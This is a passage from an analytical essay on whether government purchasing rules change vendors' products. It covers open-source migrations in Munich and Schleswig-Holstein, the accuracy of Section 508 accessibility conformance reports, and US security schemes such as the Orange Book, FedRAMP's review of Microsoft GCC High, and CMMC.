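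A new mayor who was critical of Linux took office in Munich in 2014, and in 2017 the council voted to return to Windows, reportedly at a cost of about €50 million. Supporters of the Linux project blamed politics and noted that Microsoft had moved its German headquarters to the city. The city's consultants blamed much of the trouble on how it organised its IT departments. File formats used outside the city government probably made both problems worse, because documents that opened badly gave staff more reasons to complain.

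The German state of Schleswig-Holstein is now trying something similar on about twice the scale. Its digital minister (Schrödter, 2024) planned to introduce LibreOffice at 30,000 workplaces and to replace Microsoft Office wherever possible by September 2025, shortly before Microsoft ended support for Office 2016. Moving from Windows to Linux is a separate step. By late 2025, the state had switched nearly 80% of workplaces outside the tax administration to LibreOffice and moved more than 40,000 mailboxes off Microsoft's email system.

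The state's digital ministry expects to save more than €15 million in licence fees in 2026, or about €500 per workplace, according to heise's *Goodbye, Microsoft*. After one-off investments of €9 million, the state would save a net €6 million in the first year. These forecasts come from the ministry that runs the project, and the project had early problems and drew criticism. A full account would also include the time staff lose to unfamiliar software and badly converted files.

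ODF is now Schleswig-Holstein's standard document format, as slides published by the DIHK, a German business federation, show. In 2025 the council that coordinates IT between Germany's federal and state governments also agreed to make open formats the norm for exchanging documents by 2027. If other administrations keep to that agreement, the state's staff should need Microsoft Office less than Munich's did. But Munich ran Linux for years before deciding to drop it, so it is too early to call Schleswig-Holstein's migration a lasting success.

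Neither migration required Microsoft to change its products. Both moved money to firms that already worked with open-source software.

### What created work for suppliers

The clearest French example of a policy that paid suppliers is a contract that the tax authority set up in 2005, before the circular. Under it, specialised French firms maintain open-source software and fix its bugs for much less than the usual licences cost. Other ministries later joined the contract. Since 2010 the authority has put open-source software first in every new project, including the part of its income tax system that collects data on earnings. It has also cut its use of Oracle's databases, as the head of its IT service told the Assemblée nationale inquiry.

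The contract gave small firms steady work maintaining software that the authority used. It also addressed a common reason for avoiding open-source software, the lack of a vendor responsible for it.

Elsewhere, small suppliers often struggled to win government contracts. Open-source firms in Spain, Germany, Britain and France told Interoperable Europe that tenders were too formal and expensive for them. In some countries, agencies asked for proprietary products by name, invited open-source firms to bid with no intention of hiring them, or used their bids to negotiate lower prices for proprietary software. In his letter introducing the circular, Ayrault listed leverage over software publishers among the advantages of open-source software. That leverage can save public money, but an open-source firm earns nothing if a ministry uses its bid only to get a discount from Oracle.

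In Spain, the head of a public foundation for open-source software said that large buyers hired large contractors, which passed the technical work to small specialists and kept most of the money. A preference for open-source software can therefore change which software is bought without doing much for the firms that make it.

Britain's experience shows how a preference for open software can become a paperwork exercise. The government had an open-source policy from 2004, but in 2012 Tariq Rashid of the Cabinet Office admitted that "we haven't really done that well". One official target was for every software purchase to include an analysis of the open-source option by March 2013. A department could meet that target by writing a few paragraphs explaining why it had bought its usual product.

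A second measure, Cabinet Office approval for IT projects above about £5 million, had more force. Officials asked whether departments had considered open-source software, used open standards and held a real competition. They could send a project back if the answers were poor, which gave departments a reason to take the questions seriously. Rashid put the savings at roughly £400 million in a year, but much of that may have come from ordinary cost-cutting, and the figure doesn't measure how much open-source software departments bought.

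Policies like these apply to the buying agency before any vendor, so someone has to check that the agency complies too. Italy's law had no monitoring and no penalties. Linåker and Muto also cite research finding that voluntary national policies have little effect on local governments whose leaders don't support them.

A city that wants its permit chatbot to use open AI could repeat any of these mistakes. If it leaves "open" undefined, a large vendor can supply its own definition, as Microsoft did. If it requires only that the chatbot be able to run on an open-weight model, but always runs it on the vendor's closed one, the open option will go unused, as the OSI software did. The city would do better to copy the French tax authority and pay a firm to host and maintain an open-weight model that residents actually use. If the firm does poor work, the city can hire another to run the same model.

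## Did accessibility rules lead to accessible products?

Section 508 of the US Rehabilitation Act is stricter than most open-source policies. It requires federal agencies to buy technology that people with disabilities can use, such as websites that work with screen readers, which read pages aloud to blind people. Congress added the section in 1986, but it had little force until a 1998 amendment led to technical standards and a purchasing rule, which took effect in 2001. Government Executive's *Access Granted* (2002) reported that technology companies were beginning to make more of their products accessible. But more than two decades later, fewer than half of the most-viewed federal web pages fully meet the standards, and vendors often describe their own products inaccurately. The best evidence of real change comes from university libraries that tested products and sent vendors the results.

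Section 508 binds agencies, not vendors, and it has exceptions. If no product on the market meets every standard, an agency may buy the one that best meets them. A vendor's product then only has to be more accessible than its rivals, so the requirement works more like an award criterion. According to GSA's *FY 2025 Section 508 Assessment Report*, eight agencies had 979 such exceptions in force. About half of all agencies don't track them, so the true number is probably higher.

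Europe has a similar standard for public buyers, EN 301 549, first published in 2014. It and the current US standards both draw on the Web Content Accessibility Guidelines (WCAG), which an international web standards body maintains. A vendor can therefore do much of the accessibility work once and sell to governments in both Europe and the US.

### The vendor's report on itself

Vendors usually describe a product's accessibility on a form called the Voluntary Product Accessibility Template, or VPAT. Microsoft chaired the industry group that led its design, according to EASI (2003), an organisation that promoted accessible technology. The completed form is a conformance report, in which the vendor states, point by point, how far the product meets a standard. It is normally a self-attestation, like the AI factsheets that some vendors now fill in. One line of a report on a city's permit chatbot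 might look like this:

| Criterion | Conformance level | Remarks |
|---|---|---|
| 2.1.1 Keyboard | Partially supports | Most functions are available from the keyboard. |

This criterion requires every function to work without a mouse, which many blind people and people with limited hand movement can't use. The city can't tell from the vendor's remark which functions fail. The vendor could truthfully write the same remark if the only exception were a menu for changing the chatbot's colours, which few people would mind. It could also write it if the exception were the "send" button, in which case a blind builder could type a question about a permit but never get an answer.

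GSA's *Understanding Vendor Claims in Accessibility Conformance Reports for Section 508 Conformance* tells buyers that a product that "partially supports" the standards does not conform to them. A buyer could easily miss that phrase in a long report, such as EBSCO's 35-page *Accessibility Conformance Report* (2021) for one of its library research tools.

Some remarks in real reports are no help. Laura DeLancey, a librarian at Western Kentucky University, found a vendor that claimed users could skip repetitive menu links because its "pages can be bookmarked". A skip link lets keyboard users jump past the menu to the main text, which a bookmark does not do. Another vendor wrote only that its forms "should" work with assistive technology. Oracle describes one product's support for the standards "subject to Oracle's interpretation of those standards", although it also usefully admits that the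 installation process is not accessible.

Admitted faults in a vendor's accessibility report can be a good sign. *Trust, But Verify* (Zavala and Reidsma, 2020) argues that any thorough test of a website will find faults, so a vendor that claims full support throughout has probably not looked hard for them. The University of Washington Libraries can give a report the worst mark for content if it claims full support everywhere without comment (*Libraries E-Resource Accessibility Testing*). But less experienced buyers may prefer a report that admits no faults, which gives vendors that expect such buyers a reason to leave faults out.

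### How often are the reports wrong?

University libraries have done much of the published testing of vendors' accessibility claims, because they subscribe to hundreds of databases and have their own legal duties to disabled students. In *Assessing the Accuracy of Vendor-Supplied Accessibility Documentation*, DeLancey (2015) compared 17 conformance reports with automated scans of each product's main page, a page of search results and an article. The software could check 189 of the reports' 272 points. For 37 of those 189 (19.6%), the vendor had claimed full compliance or marked the point as not applicable, but the scan found a problem. Only one of the 17 reports had no such error.

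DeLancey manually checked every error the scan found, so false alarms shouldn't have inflated the figure. But the scan could have missed problems on other pages, or problems that only a person would notice. For example, an automated tool can detect whether an image has a text description, but not whether the description is good.

Willis and O'Reilly (2020), in *Filling the Gap in Database Usability*, avoided some of these limits by testing manually. They trained a graduate student at Wichita State University to work through each of the library's 351 databases with a keyboard and a screen reader, and to check at least three items in each. Vendors had supplied conformance reports for 227 of the databases:

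| Result of the manual test | Databases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Matched the vendor's claims on every criterion | 10 | 4% |
| Differed on one criterion | 138 | 61% |
| Differed on two or more criteria | 79 | 35% |

(Some later work gives the share of accurate reports as 10%, including Tucker, Rall and Ireton (2026), in *Voluntary Product Accessibility Templates*, but 10 is the number of databases.)

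Only 4% of databases fully matched their reports, whereas DeLancey found errors in about 20% of individual points. These results are more alike than they look. The Wichita figures imply at least 138 + (2 × 79) = 296 mismatches. About 1,280 of the student's checks applied to these databases, so the error rate per point was roughly 23%. When a fifth of points are wrong, few whole reports will be right. DeLancey's scans could check about 11 points per report, and if each had an independent 80% chance of being correct, the chance of a perfect report would be:

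0.8^11 ≈ 0.09

That would be one or two reports out of 17, and she found one.

A few large vendors supplied 214 of the 351 Wichita databases, usually on a shared platform, so one fault could count against dozens of databases. Skip links were the most common cause of mismatches, and 159 of the 227 databases with reports had at least a minor skip-link problem. Repairing the skip link on one large vendor's platform could sharply raise the share of accurate reports.

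Willis and O'Reilly think many errors occurred because vendors changed their products without updating their reports, and others because vendors didn't understand what disabled users need. Neither involves deliberate deception, but that doesn't help a student who can't reach the search results.

Zavala and Reidsma spot-checked seven large vendors for Grand Valley State University and found problems missing from every vendor's accessibility report. Taylor & Francis had claimed full compliance, but its site had the most faults, including a loop near the end of the page that trapped keyboard users. Even faults that vendors reported accurately could go unrepaired. Oxford University Press admitted in 2017 to unlabelled form fields and poor keyboard navigation, and the same faults were still there more than two years later. The spot checks took less than 90 minutes in total, so lack of time is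 a weak reason for buyers not to test products.

### Do federal agencies check?

Many agencies include accessibility requirements in their contracts but don't check that the products meet them. Of the 60 agencies that reported on their technology buying for GSA's assessment of fiscal 2025, 48% said they almost always included all the applicable accessibility requirements in their solicitations. Only about 30% said they almost always verified that the delivered product met them, and about a quarter said they rarely or never did.

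GSA converted the answers into scores out of 5. Agencies averaged 3.44 for acquisition practice, 2.00 for testing and repairing their technology, and 1.96 for conformance.

The scoring method inflates the average acquisition score. An agency earned no marks for answering "never" and full marks for "almost always", but it also earned full marks if a question did not apply to it. Four agencies that said they don't buy technology therefore scored 5 out of 5 for acquisition. Without them, the average falls to about 3.3.

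The conformance score, in contrast, may make federal technology look worse than it is. An agency that didn't track its test results for a type of technology scored zero for that type, whatever its quality. A web page with a single fault also counted as a failure, even if most disabled people could use it. The results for the items that agencies did test are more informative:

| Type of technology | Share tested in the past year | Share of tested items that fully conformed |
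|---|---|---|
| Public web pages | 37% | 72% |
| Internal web pages | 53% | 65% |
| Public documents | 25% | 38% |
| Software | 5% | 47% |
| Hardware | 4% | 83% |

These items are not a random sample. Among the most-visited public web pages, only 37% of those tested fully conformed. Agencies write many of their own pages and documents but buy most of their software and hardware from vendors. They tested very little software or hardware, so the assessment is better evidence of how rarely agencies check vendors' products than of how accessible those products are.

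GSA found no meaningful correlation between agencies' acquisition scores and their conformance scores. Its explanation is that requirements achieve little when nobody verifies them. But a real effect of good purchasing could also be hard to see in these scores. Most of the conformance score depends on web pages, documents and videos, and a better contract with a software vendor wouldn't improve a web page written by the agency's own staff. Agencies that test more of their technology also tend to report lower conformance.

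Another 43 agencies didn't respond. All of the figures are self-reported, and GSA did not validate them independently. In the previous year's assessment, 182 of 245 respondents submitted at least one answer that failed a validation check, according to Federal News Network's *Five takeaways from GSA's latest Section 508 assessment*. The criteria changed for fiscal 2025, so the new scores can't show whether accessibility has improved or declined.

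### What happened when libraries tested together

Conformance reports have at least become easier to obtain. When DeLancey collected hers, only one of the 17 vendors had published its report online. Another took nine months to send a copy, and a third still hadn't sent one after ten. Tucker and colleagues looked for reports from 15 publishers and database companies and obtained all of them, 13 from the vendors' own websites. All but one dated from 2024 or 2025. The samples contain different vendors, and Tucker and colleagues deliberately included five major publishers, but that probably doesn't explain all of such a large difference.

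There is much less evidence that the reports have become more accurate. Tucker and colleagues interviewed four academic librarians. One, who had more than a decade of experience, had seen measurable improvement but warned that the reports "should not be taken at face value". Tucker and colleagues did not test the vendors' claims.

Testing takes librarians a lot of time. One interviewee, who had to assess about 100 providers, said that accessibility "has kind of eaten my job". Libraries across the country subscribe to the same databases, so it makes little sense for each to test them separately. The Big Ten Academic Alliance, a group of large American universities, began paying outside consultants to test products in 2017, and other library groups later joined it to form the Library Accessibility Alliance. The consultants test about two products a month, working through ordinary tasks such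 as searching and opening an article. The Big Ten Academic Alliance's *Library E-Resource Accessibility Testing* explains that vendors receive the results and a consultation for free, and that anyone can read the evaluations and the vendors' replies.

One librarian interviewed by Tucker and colleagues said that after such a test, the library waited for a new conformance report the vendor was preparing, then compared it with the places where the product hadn't worked. The librarian saw improvement, but this is only one case, and the vendor may have planned some of the repairs anyway.

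Individual universities have had similar results. At the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill, staff who needed remote work during the pandemic tested 80 databases and 33 video collections. Burmeister and Walston report in *Auditing Accessibility with Remote User Testing* that the data-mapping site Social Explorer fixed every problem they had raised except the accessibility of its maps, which it put off as a larger task. Another vendor showed them prototypes with better screen-reader support. Of the 23 vendors, seven never replied, one replied with a sales brochure, and one accepted that its product didn't comply but offered no plan to fix it.

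*Improving Web Accessibility One Vendor at a Time* (2022), from the University of Washington Libraries, reports that the library told the publisher IGI Global that its e-book site had failed the library's tests. IGI Global arranged a meeting with its developers and then sent a timetable of improvements. The timetable was only a plan, but the publisher also asked the library to retest the site as the work progressed. The library had some leverage because it may decline to renew products that fail its checks.

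These examples are the clearest evidence that purchasing can change technology. A subscription database is usually the same for every customer, so when Social Explorer made its repairs for North Carolina, other subscribers presumably got them too. Many of the faults were also easy to fix. A developer can label a button in minutes, and no other customer will object to the change.

The libraries also had help from the law. A federal rule will require public universities' digital content to meet WCAG. It was due to apply from April 2026, but the Department of Justice postponed the date by a year. Vendors may have improved their products partly because they knew every public university would soon ask for the same thing. But they learned about specific faults, such as broken buttons, from the libraries' tests rather than from the law.

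### Did large vendors build accessibility in?

The best evidence that Section 508 changed mainstream products concerns operating systems. In a 2004 talk, *Challenges of FOSS AT*, Peter Korn, who worked on accessibility at Sun Microsystems, linked the law to projects at three companies: Sun's work on GNOME, a free desktop for Linux and similar systems; Microsoft's UI Automation, which lets screen readers and other tools operate ordinary programs; and a spoken interface at Apple. Apple released the interface in 2005 as VoiceOver, a screen reader built into every new Mac, so home users also got it at no extra cost.

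Sun Microsystems' *GNOME 2.0 Desktop for the Solaris Operating Environment Accessibility Guide* also mentions Section 508 as a reason for greater awareness of accessible software. Since GNOME is free, Sun's work reached people who had never paid Sun. But the work depended heavily on developers Sun employed. The journalist Nathan Willis reported in *Oracle layoffs and GNOME accessibility* (2010) that after Oracle bought Sun, it laid off developers from the accessibility team, which had also contributed to Firefox and OpenOffice.

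In the Microsoft blog post *It's Time to Update the U.S. Public Accessibility Procurement Standard*, Alex Li calls procurement policies "powerful tools" for making technology accessible and describes Section 508 as the de facto standard worldwide.

Sun and Microsoft were in a good position to know why they did this work, but companies also like to present themselves as responsive to the law. Disability groups and the threat of lawsuits were also pushing them to do it. The evidence lacks a comparison like Simcoe and Toffel's study of green building, perhaps between software firms that sold a lot to the government in 2001 and similar firms that sold little. Without one, we can reasonably think that Section 508 contributed to these features, but we can't say how much.

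Mike Gifford of the digital services firm CivicActions is much more critical. He told Federal News Network that the government should insist on accessible software from its vendors, because "they haven't been for the last 30 years". This is compatible with Korn's account, because a few operating-system companies could add accessibility tools for everyone, while thousands of software firms and web teams still had to make their own products work with them. For example, a Mac can come with an excellent screen reader, but the screen reader can't tell a blind person what a button does if the website's developer never labelled it.

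There is even less evidence that EN 301 549 made products more accessible. The librarians in Tucker and colleagues' study thought vendors that serve European markets tended to know more about accessibility. That may be partly due to European purchasing rules, but since June 2025 the European Accessibility Act has also applied directly to many products and services sold to consumers, so a vendor might improve its e-books to comply with the Act rather than to satisfy public buyers. The European standard has at least affected paperwork in the United States, since the Association for Computing Machinery, based in New York, uses the EN 301 549 edition of the form for its digital library.

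### Compliance for $490 a year

Some companies sell a shortcut called an accessibility overlay. A website's owner adds this code to existing pages instead of rebuilding them, and it tries to detect and correct faults automatically when someone visits. One of the best-known overlays is accessWidget, which its maker, accessiBe, advertised as using AI. The law firm Fredrikson quotes an advertisement that promised compliance with WCAG and American disability law "in 48 hours for only $490 per year".

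In January 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which acts against deceptive advertising, alleged that such claims by accessiBe about its product accessWidget were false, misleading or unsubstantiated. According to the complaint, accessWidget had sometimes failed to make basic parts of websites accessible, including menus, headings, tables and images. The FTC also alleged that accessiBe had made articles and reviews look like independent opinions and failed to disclose its connections to the reviewers. The company agreed to pay $1 million to settle.

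An overlay can do some good if it corrects real faults. But a website owner who only wants to look compliant can use one to show visible effort for far less than the cost of repairing the site. In the vendor model, that owner is buying paper compliance at a low d. Some buyers have become suspicious of overlays. The Big Ten Academic Alliance's *Vendor Cookbook* warns companies that sell to universities that such add-ons may not work or may even make things worse.

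An overlay may not offer much legal protection either. Fredrikson notes that scores of companies that used accessiBe have faced lawsuits over inaccessible websites. Some of these customers may have believed the false advertising and made false claims of their own in good faith.

The FTC's final order bars accessiBe from claiming that its automated products can make any website comply with WCAG, unless it has evidence. The order is about advertising, so it doesn't ban accessWidget or require anyone who installed it to repair their website.

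## Did security requirements lead to secure products?

The US government has probably tried harder to get security than any other quality in the computers and software it buys. Since the 1980s it has had its own experts examine products, relied on assessors that vendors hire, and accepted vendors' signed statements. These efforts helped make access controls and audit logs standard in operating systems, but there is little evidence that approved products were harder to attack than others. In 2026 the government cancelled one scheme and suspended outside assessments in another because officials thought they burdened vendors too much.

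| Scheme | What it demands | Who checks | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orange Book (1983) | Security features in operating systems | Government evaluators | Gave way to the Common Criteria in 1999 |
| FedRAMP (2011) | Standard protections in cloud services | An assessor the vendor pays, then an agency and the FedRAMP office | Running with a small staff |
| Software attestation (2022) | Secure development practices | The vendor | Cancelled in January 2026 |
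| CMMC (in contracts from 2025) | Protection of sensitive data on contractors' own systems | The contractor and, for some contracts, an outside assessor | Outside assessments suspended in July 2026 |

### The Orange Book

In August 1983 a computer security centre at the National Security Agency published the Orange Book, a set of criteria for judging whether a computer could hold classified information safely. Vendors submitted their operating systems, and evaluators from the government and its research centres assigned each one to a class.

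| Class | Main demand | Evaluations completed, 1984–1998 |
|---|---|---|
| C1 | Users can restrict access to their files | 1 |
| C2 | Also individual logins, an audit log and no leftover data in new files | 32 |
| B1 | Also classification labels that override users' choices | 28 |
| B2, B3 and A1 | Also increasingly rigorous design, up to mathematical verification | 15 |

The counts are sums of yearly figures from Steven Lipner's *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book* (2015), and they include repeat evaluations of new versions. Lipner reviewed the criteria before publication and later ran Microsoft's secure development programme, so he knows the subject well but has seen much of it from the vendors' side.

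The centre expected vendors to start at C2 and move up as demand grew, but there was little demand for the higher classes. Labels make a computer awkward to use. A clerk who has opened a secret file may be unable to copy even a harmless sentence from it into an unclassified email. A message system of this kind proved almost unusable when the Naval Research Laboratory tried it out. Commercial customers didn't want labels at all. Digital Equipment cancelled its high-security system in 1990 because the market was too small, and IBM stopped selling its B2 product and gave it to a consulting firm.

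The government then concentrated on C2. A 1987 policy required agencies that handled national security information to use C2 systems, under the slogan "C2 by '92". But by the end of 1991 the centre had completed only 24 evaluations of any class, about three a year. Its busiest year was 1994, two years after the deadline, when it completed 17. Agencies could get exceptions, and with so few evaluated products, many probably needed them.

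One reason for the delays was that vendors and evaluators disagreed about what the criteria meant. A 1982 draft had named real products as examples of each class, but the centre removed them, so evaluators had only the text to interpret. The draft had listed IBM's security product RACF as an example of C2, but in 1984 RACF got only a C1 because it couldn't guarantee that a new file would contain no remnants of a deleted one. IBM's engineers thought this protection would slow the computer too much, but a competing product had it and got a C2. In 1988 a contributor to the evaluators' online forum defined "security relevant" as "anything which the evaluation community feels may be relevant to system security", which vendors could hardly design a product to meet. Worked examples would have helped vendors, just as they would help cities fill in the blank annexes of the EU model clauses.

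Evaluators also began asking for detailed design documents, even for C2 products, because they couldn't understand the systems without them. Vendors hired staff or contractors to write these documents, which satisfied the evaluators but didn't guide the developers.

The programme did affect ordinary products. Most major vendors submitted their standard operating systems for C2 evaluation, so businesses that had never heard of the Orange Book got the same features. Access controls and the other C2 features are common today, though Lipner considers it an open question whether vendors would have added them anyway. Many probably would have, since any company with several people on one computer has a use for private files. In the vendor model, C2 features had a low X and labels had a high one, so it makes sense that only the C2 features spread.

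Any effect on security itself is harder to find. In the late 1990s, outside researchers began to demonstrate flaws in commercial software, and evaluated products proved no more resistant to attack than others. A computer can have an excellent login screen and still contain a programming error that lets an attacker bypass it. Lipner concludes that the programme did more harm than good, partly because the government was too small a customer to change how vendors built their products.

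The Common Criteria replaced the Orange Book and its European counterpart in 1999, so that vendors no longer needed separate evaluations on each side of the Atlantic. The new evaluations required just as much documentation at first, but member countries later moved to narrow tests of specific features. In 2014 the American scheme said that broad evaluations of operating systems didn't improve security enough to justify their cost.

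### FedRAMP and Microsoft's GCC High

Agencies now get much of their software as cloud services, which run on the vendor's computers. The Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP) is meant to spare each agency from vetting these services from scratch. The vendor hires and pays an accredited assessor, an agency that wants the service does its own review, and FedRAMP's office makes a final check. Other agencies can then rely on the result.

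In March 2026 ProPublica described how Microsoft's GCC High, a version of Office 365 for sensitive government data, got through this process. By early 2020 the Justice Department had accepted the product and was preparing to use it. FedRAMP's reviewers then asked Microsoft for diagrams of how data moves between its servers and where the data is encrypted. An email may pass through many servers, and an intruder could read it wherever it is unencrypted. Microsoft said drawing diagrams for every service would be too difficult, so the reviewers asked it to start with email. Months later Microsoft sent a paper on its encryption strategy that didn't say where the data was encrypted. Former reviewers said Amazon and Google routinely provided this kind of detail.

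Microsoft's assessors apparently had similar trouble. A former reviewer said that two firms, Coalfire and Kratos, told FedRAMP privately in 2020 that they could barely get the information they needed, if at all. FedRAMP had encouraged assessors to pass on such concerns in confidence, because it knew they might not want to criticise a paying client in an official report. Kratos, which had recommended the product, says it would never approve a product it couldn't fully vet and that Microsoft supplied all the required diagrams.

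FedRAMP ended the review in October 2023, after 480 hours of work and 18 technical sessions, but the Justice Department sided with Microsoft and pressed for approval. A new FedRAMP director restarted the review in 2024. His team finished reviewing only two of the many services in GCC High and found fundamental problems, including in how Microsoft scanned for vulnerabilities and how quickly it fixed them. The team reported a "lack of confidence in assessing the system's overall security posture". It still favoured approval with conditions, because refusal would affect agencies already using the product. FedRAMP approved GCC High on 26 December 2024 and warned of unknown risks in an attached report.

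Microsoft told ProPublica that it had provided "comprehensive documentation", fixed problems where possible and met FedRAMP's conditions. John Bergin, who represented the company in the talks, said its diagrams were always missing something because there was no standard for them. He also argued that FedRAMP should accept the assessors' findings because it approves the assessors. GSA, which runs FedRAMP, didn't answer questions about GCC High, but said the programme had strengthened its oversight since 2020 and that paying assessors in this way creates no inherent conflict of interest for professional auditors.

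FedRAMP gave Microsoft a template, which weakens Bergin's complaint about standards. Still, the reviewers couldn't verify the encryption, but the evidence doesn't show that it was weak. FedRAMP approval didn't guarantee security either. In 2023, Chinese hackers stole senior officials' emails through GCC, a cheaper Microsoft product that FedRAMP had already approved.

Microsoft ended another of its practices only after the press exposed it. The company had used engineers based in China to help maintain government systems, although the Justice Department barred foreigners from such work. Microsoft didn't mention these engineers in the security plan it gave the department for GCC High, though it says it told officials about them before 2020. A Justice Department employee said officials learned of the arrangement from ProPublica's reporting in 2025.

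FedRAMP's reviewers asked good questions but had little power to make Microsoft answer them, because agencies could use GCC High during the review. FedRAMP's public website listed the product as "in process", which helped Microsoft sell it, and by 2024 other agencies and defence contractors such as Boeing were using it. In the vendor model, Microsoft already had most of R, and P was small because a refusal would have hurt Microsoft's customers too.

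A ban on unapproved services would have forced the Justice Department to keep using its old data centres for nearly five more years, though it considered the cloud an improvement. A better rule might let an agency use a service for one year and extend that permission only if the vendor has supplied the missing documents. The agency would also need a workable way to stop using the service, or the deadline would be no more credible than FedRAMP's threats were.

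FedRAMP has since lost much of its capacity to check products. It has about two dozen employees and an annual budget of $10 million, the lowest in a decade, and it is approving products at a record pace. In a 2024 memorandum, the White House called on FedRAMP to validate vendors' security claims. GSA now describes FedRAMP's role as "not to determine if a cloud service is secure enough" but to give agencies the information to decide for themselves. Many agencies don't have the staff to do that, and the administration is encouraging them to adopt AI tools that run in the cloud.

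### A signed statement about secure development

In September 2022 the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) told agencies to obtain a self-attestation from software vendors before using their products. The vendor had to state that it followed certain secure development practices, such as checking its code for vulnerabilities. The rule covered almost all software, from operating systems to cloud applications. A standard form followed in March 2024. If a vendor couldn't sign, the agency had to ask OMB for more time to keep using the product.

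OMB cancelled the requirement on 23 January 2026 in memorandum M-26-05. OMB's director, Russell Vought, said the rules had imposed "unproven and burdensome software accounting processes that prioritized compliance over genuine security investments". OMB also thought the rules had distracted agencies from writing requirements suited to their own risks and had failed to address insecure hardware. According to the law blog Inside Government Contracts, agencies may still ask for the form, or for a list of a product's software components, but no longer have to.

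SAFECode, an industry association that promotes secure software, took the opposite view. It didn't find the form especially burdensome, because a vendor with a mature security programme already followed the practices and only had to say so. Its main complaint had been that the form covered too few practices. The form also gave vendors a single set of requirements to meet. If each agency now writes its own, custom paperwork will take up time that vendors could have spent on security.

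This is a good argument that the form was easy for vendors to meet, but a weaker one that it improved security. If a well-run vendor could sign without changing anything, the form improved security only where a less careful vendor adopted the practices rather than lie or lose the sale. Neither Vought nor SAFECode counts such vendors. "Unproven" is therefore fair, although the form had existed for less than two years, which was hardly long enough to show whether it worked.

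The government could have tested the form before giving up on it. SAFECode says that a normal secure development process produces records, so officials could have picked 50 vendors at random and asked to see theirs. The results would have shown whether the form gave agencies useful information and which of those vendors to worry about. Leaving each agency to write its own requirements may repeat the problem in Swedish cleaning tenders, where buyers asked for the same thing in many different ways.

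### Defence contractors that scored themselves

The Pentagon also relied mostly on contractors to assess their own security. Since 2016 it has required those that handle certain sensitive but unclassified information to meet 110 security requirements, such as controls on who can log in to their systems. In 2019 the department's inspector general found that contractors weren't consistently meeting the requirements, and in 2020 the Pentagon set up the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification, or CMMC, to check compliance.

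GAO's *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026) describes the scheme's three levels. Level 1 covers less sensitive contract information and requires a yearly self-assessment against 15 requirements. Level 2 covers all 110 requirements. At this level, contractors with defence-related information need a certificate from an outside assessor every three years, while others may assess themselves. Level 3 adds 24 requirements for the most critical information and uses government assessors.

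The Pentagon began putting self-assessments into contracts on 10 November 2025 and planned to add the outside assessments a year later. It suspended the outside assessments on 13 July 2026. The Department of War (the administration's new name for the Defense Department) said in *Forging the Arsenal of Freedom* (2026) that compliance costs were driving innovative companies out of defence work. Contractors must still meet the 110 requirements, but for now the Pentagon relies on self-assessments and a limited number of government checks.

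By September the Pentagon had received more than 1,100 responses to its request for comments, and over half supported the pause (SC Media, *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback*, 2026). This is not surprising, since the responses came from contractors affected by the scheme. In late October a task force outlined short-term and medium-term changes (Federal News Network, *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC*, 2026). Katie Arrington, a former Pentagon chief information officer, had urged the department not to loosen the standard (*CMMC Works. Now let’s sharpen it*, 2026).

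Contractors report their compliance as a score, which starts at 110 and drops by one, three or five points for each unmet requirement, to a minimum of −203. In January 2021 a contractor called MORSE gave itself 104. According to the Department of Justice, an outside consultant told MORSE in July 2022 that its score was actually −142. MORSE later reached a settlement with the department. It denied any wrongdoing and told SecurityWeek that an outside party had since validated a score of 110.

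The 246-point difference is more than three quarters of the scale. A case that ends in a settlement is unlikely to be typical, but other evidence also suggests that many contractors fell short. PubKGroup reported that, according to John Ellis of the Defense Contract Management Agency, only 25% of the companies the agency had assessed over several years complied with the 110 requirements. He didn't say how the agency chose them, and it may have looked for companies that seemed risky.

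An annual survey of contractors, described by MeriTalk (2026), found that self-reported scores have risen sharply while contractors' confidence in them has fallen:

| Year | Average self-reported score | Very or extremely confident in own score |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | −12 | 94% |
| 2025 | +33 | 89% |
| 2026 | +51 | 65% |

The 2026 survey questioned 302 contractors in May, before the suspension, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *US Defense Contractors Admit Their Rising CMMC Scores May Not Be Accurate* (2026). Many then expected an outside assessment within a year or two, which would have given them a reason to improve their security and to recheck answers they had once given casually. More careful answers alone would tend to lower the scores, so the rise suggests that contractors made some real security improvements. But only 67% of those surveyed had submitted a score. The survey's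 sponsor, CyberSheath, sells compliance services and benefits if contractors doubt their own assessments.

Only 63% of the surveyed contractors that had already had an outside assessment said they passed at the first attempt, although nearly all had paid for help preparing. They had also gone through the process before most contracts required it, so they were probably better prepared than average. Comparing each company's own score with its assessor's result would be more informative, but the published figures don't include that comparison.

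### How much would outside assessments cost?

The Pentagon's main argument for the suspension is cost. MeriTalk cites Small Business Administration estimates that each certification costs a small business $593,800 if it needs an outside assessment and about $388,600 if it can assess itself. If the two groups are otherwise similar, outside assessment adds about $205,000, or roughly a third of the total. The suspension doesn't remove the rest, which is the cost of meeting the requirements and documenting the work. Some of that is probably for security measures that contractors should have had in place years ago.

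These are still large sums for a small manufacturer, and small businesses make up about three quarters of the Pentagon's contractors. If the cost drives many of them out, the Pentagon will have fewer suppliers. But self-assessment also drives out honest firms, because a contractor that pays for real security has to compete with one that only claims to have it. In the same survey, 90% of contractors supported legally required minimum standards, so most don't seem to object to the requirements themselves.

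Occasional government checks would cost contractors less, but they deter cheating only if the penalty is large. Suppose a company could save $300,000 by skipping security work, and officials inspect one contractor in twenty. Doing the work would be cheaper only if the company expected to lose more than $6 million if caught ($300,000 ÷ 0.05). Losing a contract might cost a large contractor that much, but a small supplier of machine parts might not have that much to lose. The Pentagon could inspect small suppliers more often, or require outside assessments only where a leak would do the most damage.

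Outside assessments have weaknesses too. GAO warned that there might not be enough assessors, and that the Pentagon could undermine the scheme by granting many waivers to deal with the shortage. The compliance vendor PreVeil counted about 1,600 Level 2 certificates by June 2026, while the Pentagon has around 200,000 contractors, though many don't need one. The Pentagon's inspector general also found that the department hadn't properly ensured that assessment firms met all the conditions before authorising them (Reuters, *DoD audit flags weaknesses in cybersecurity certification vetting, heightening compliance risks*, 2026). The inspector general recommended, among other things, verifying that every authorised firm had signed its agreement and code of conduct.

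Even so, the prospect of an assessor checking their scores seems to have made contractors take them more seriously. The Pentagon will now probably learn less about whether the scores are accurate.

### SOC 2 reports

Private buyers mostly rely on SOC 2 reports. For these, a vendor pays an accounting firm to judge the vendor's controls against general criteria set by the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. A Type 1 report covers whether the controls were suitably designed on a particular date. A Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period, often six or twelve months, so it is much more useful to a buyer.

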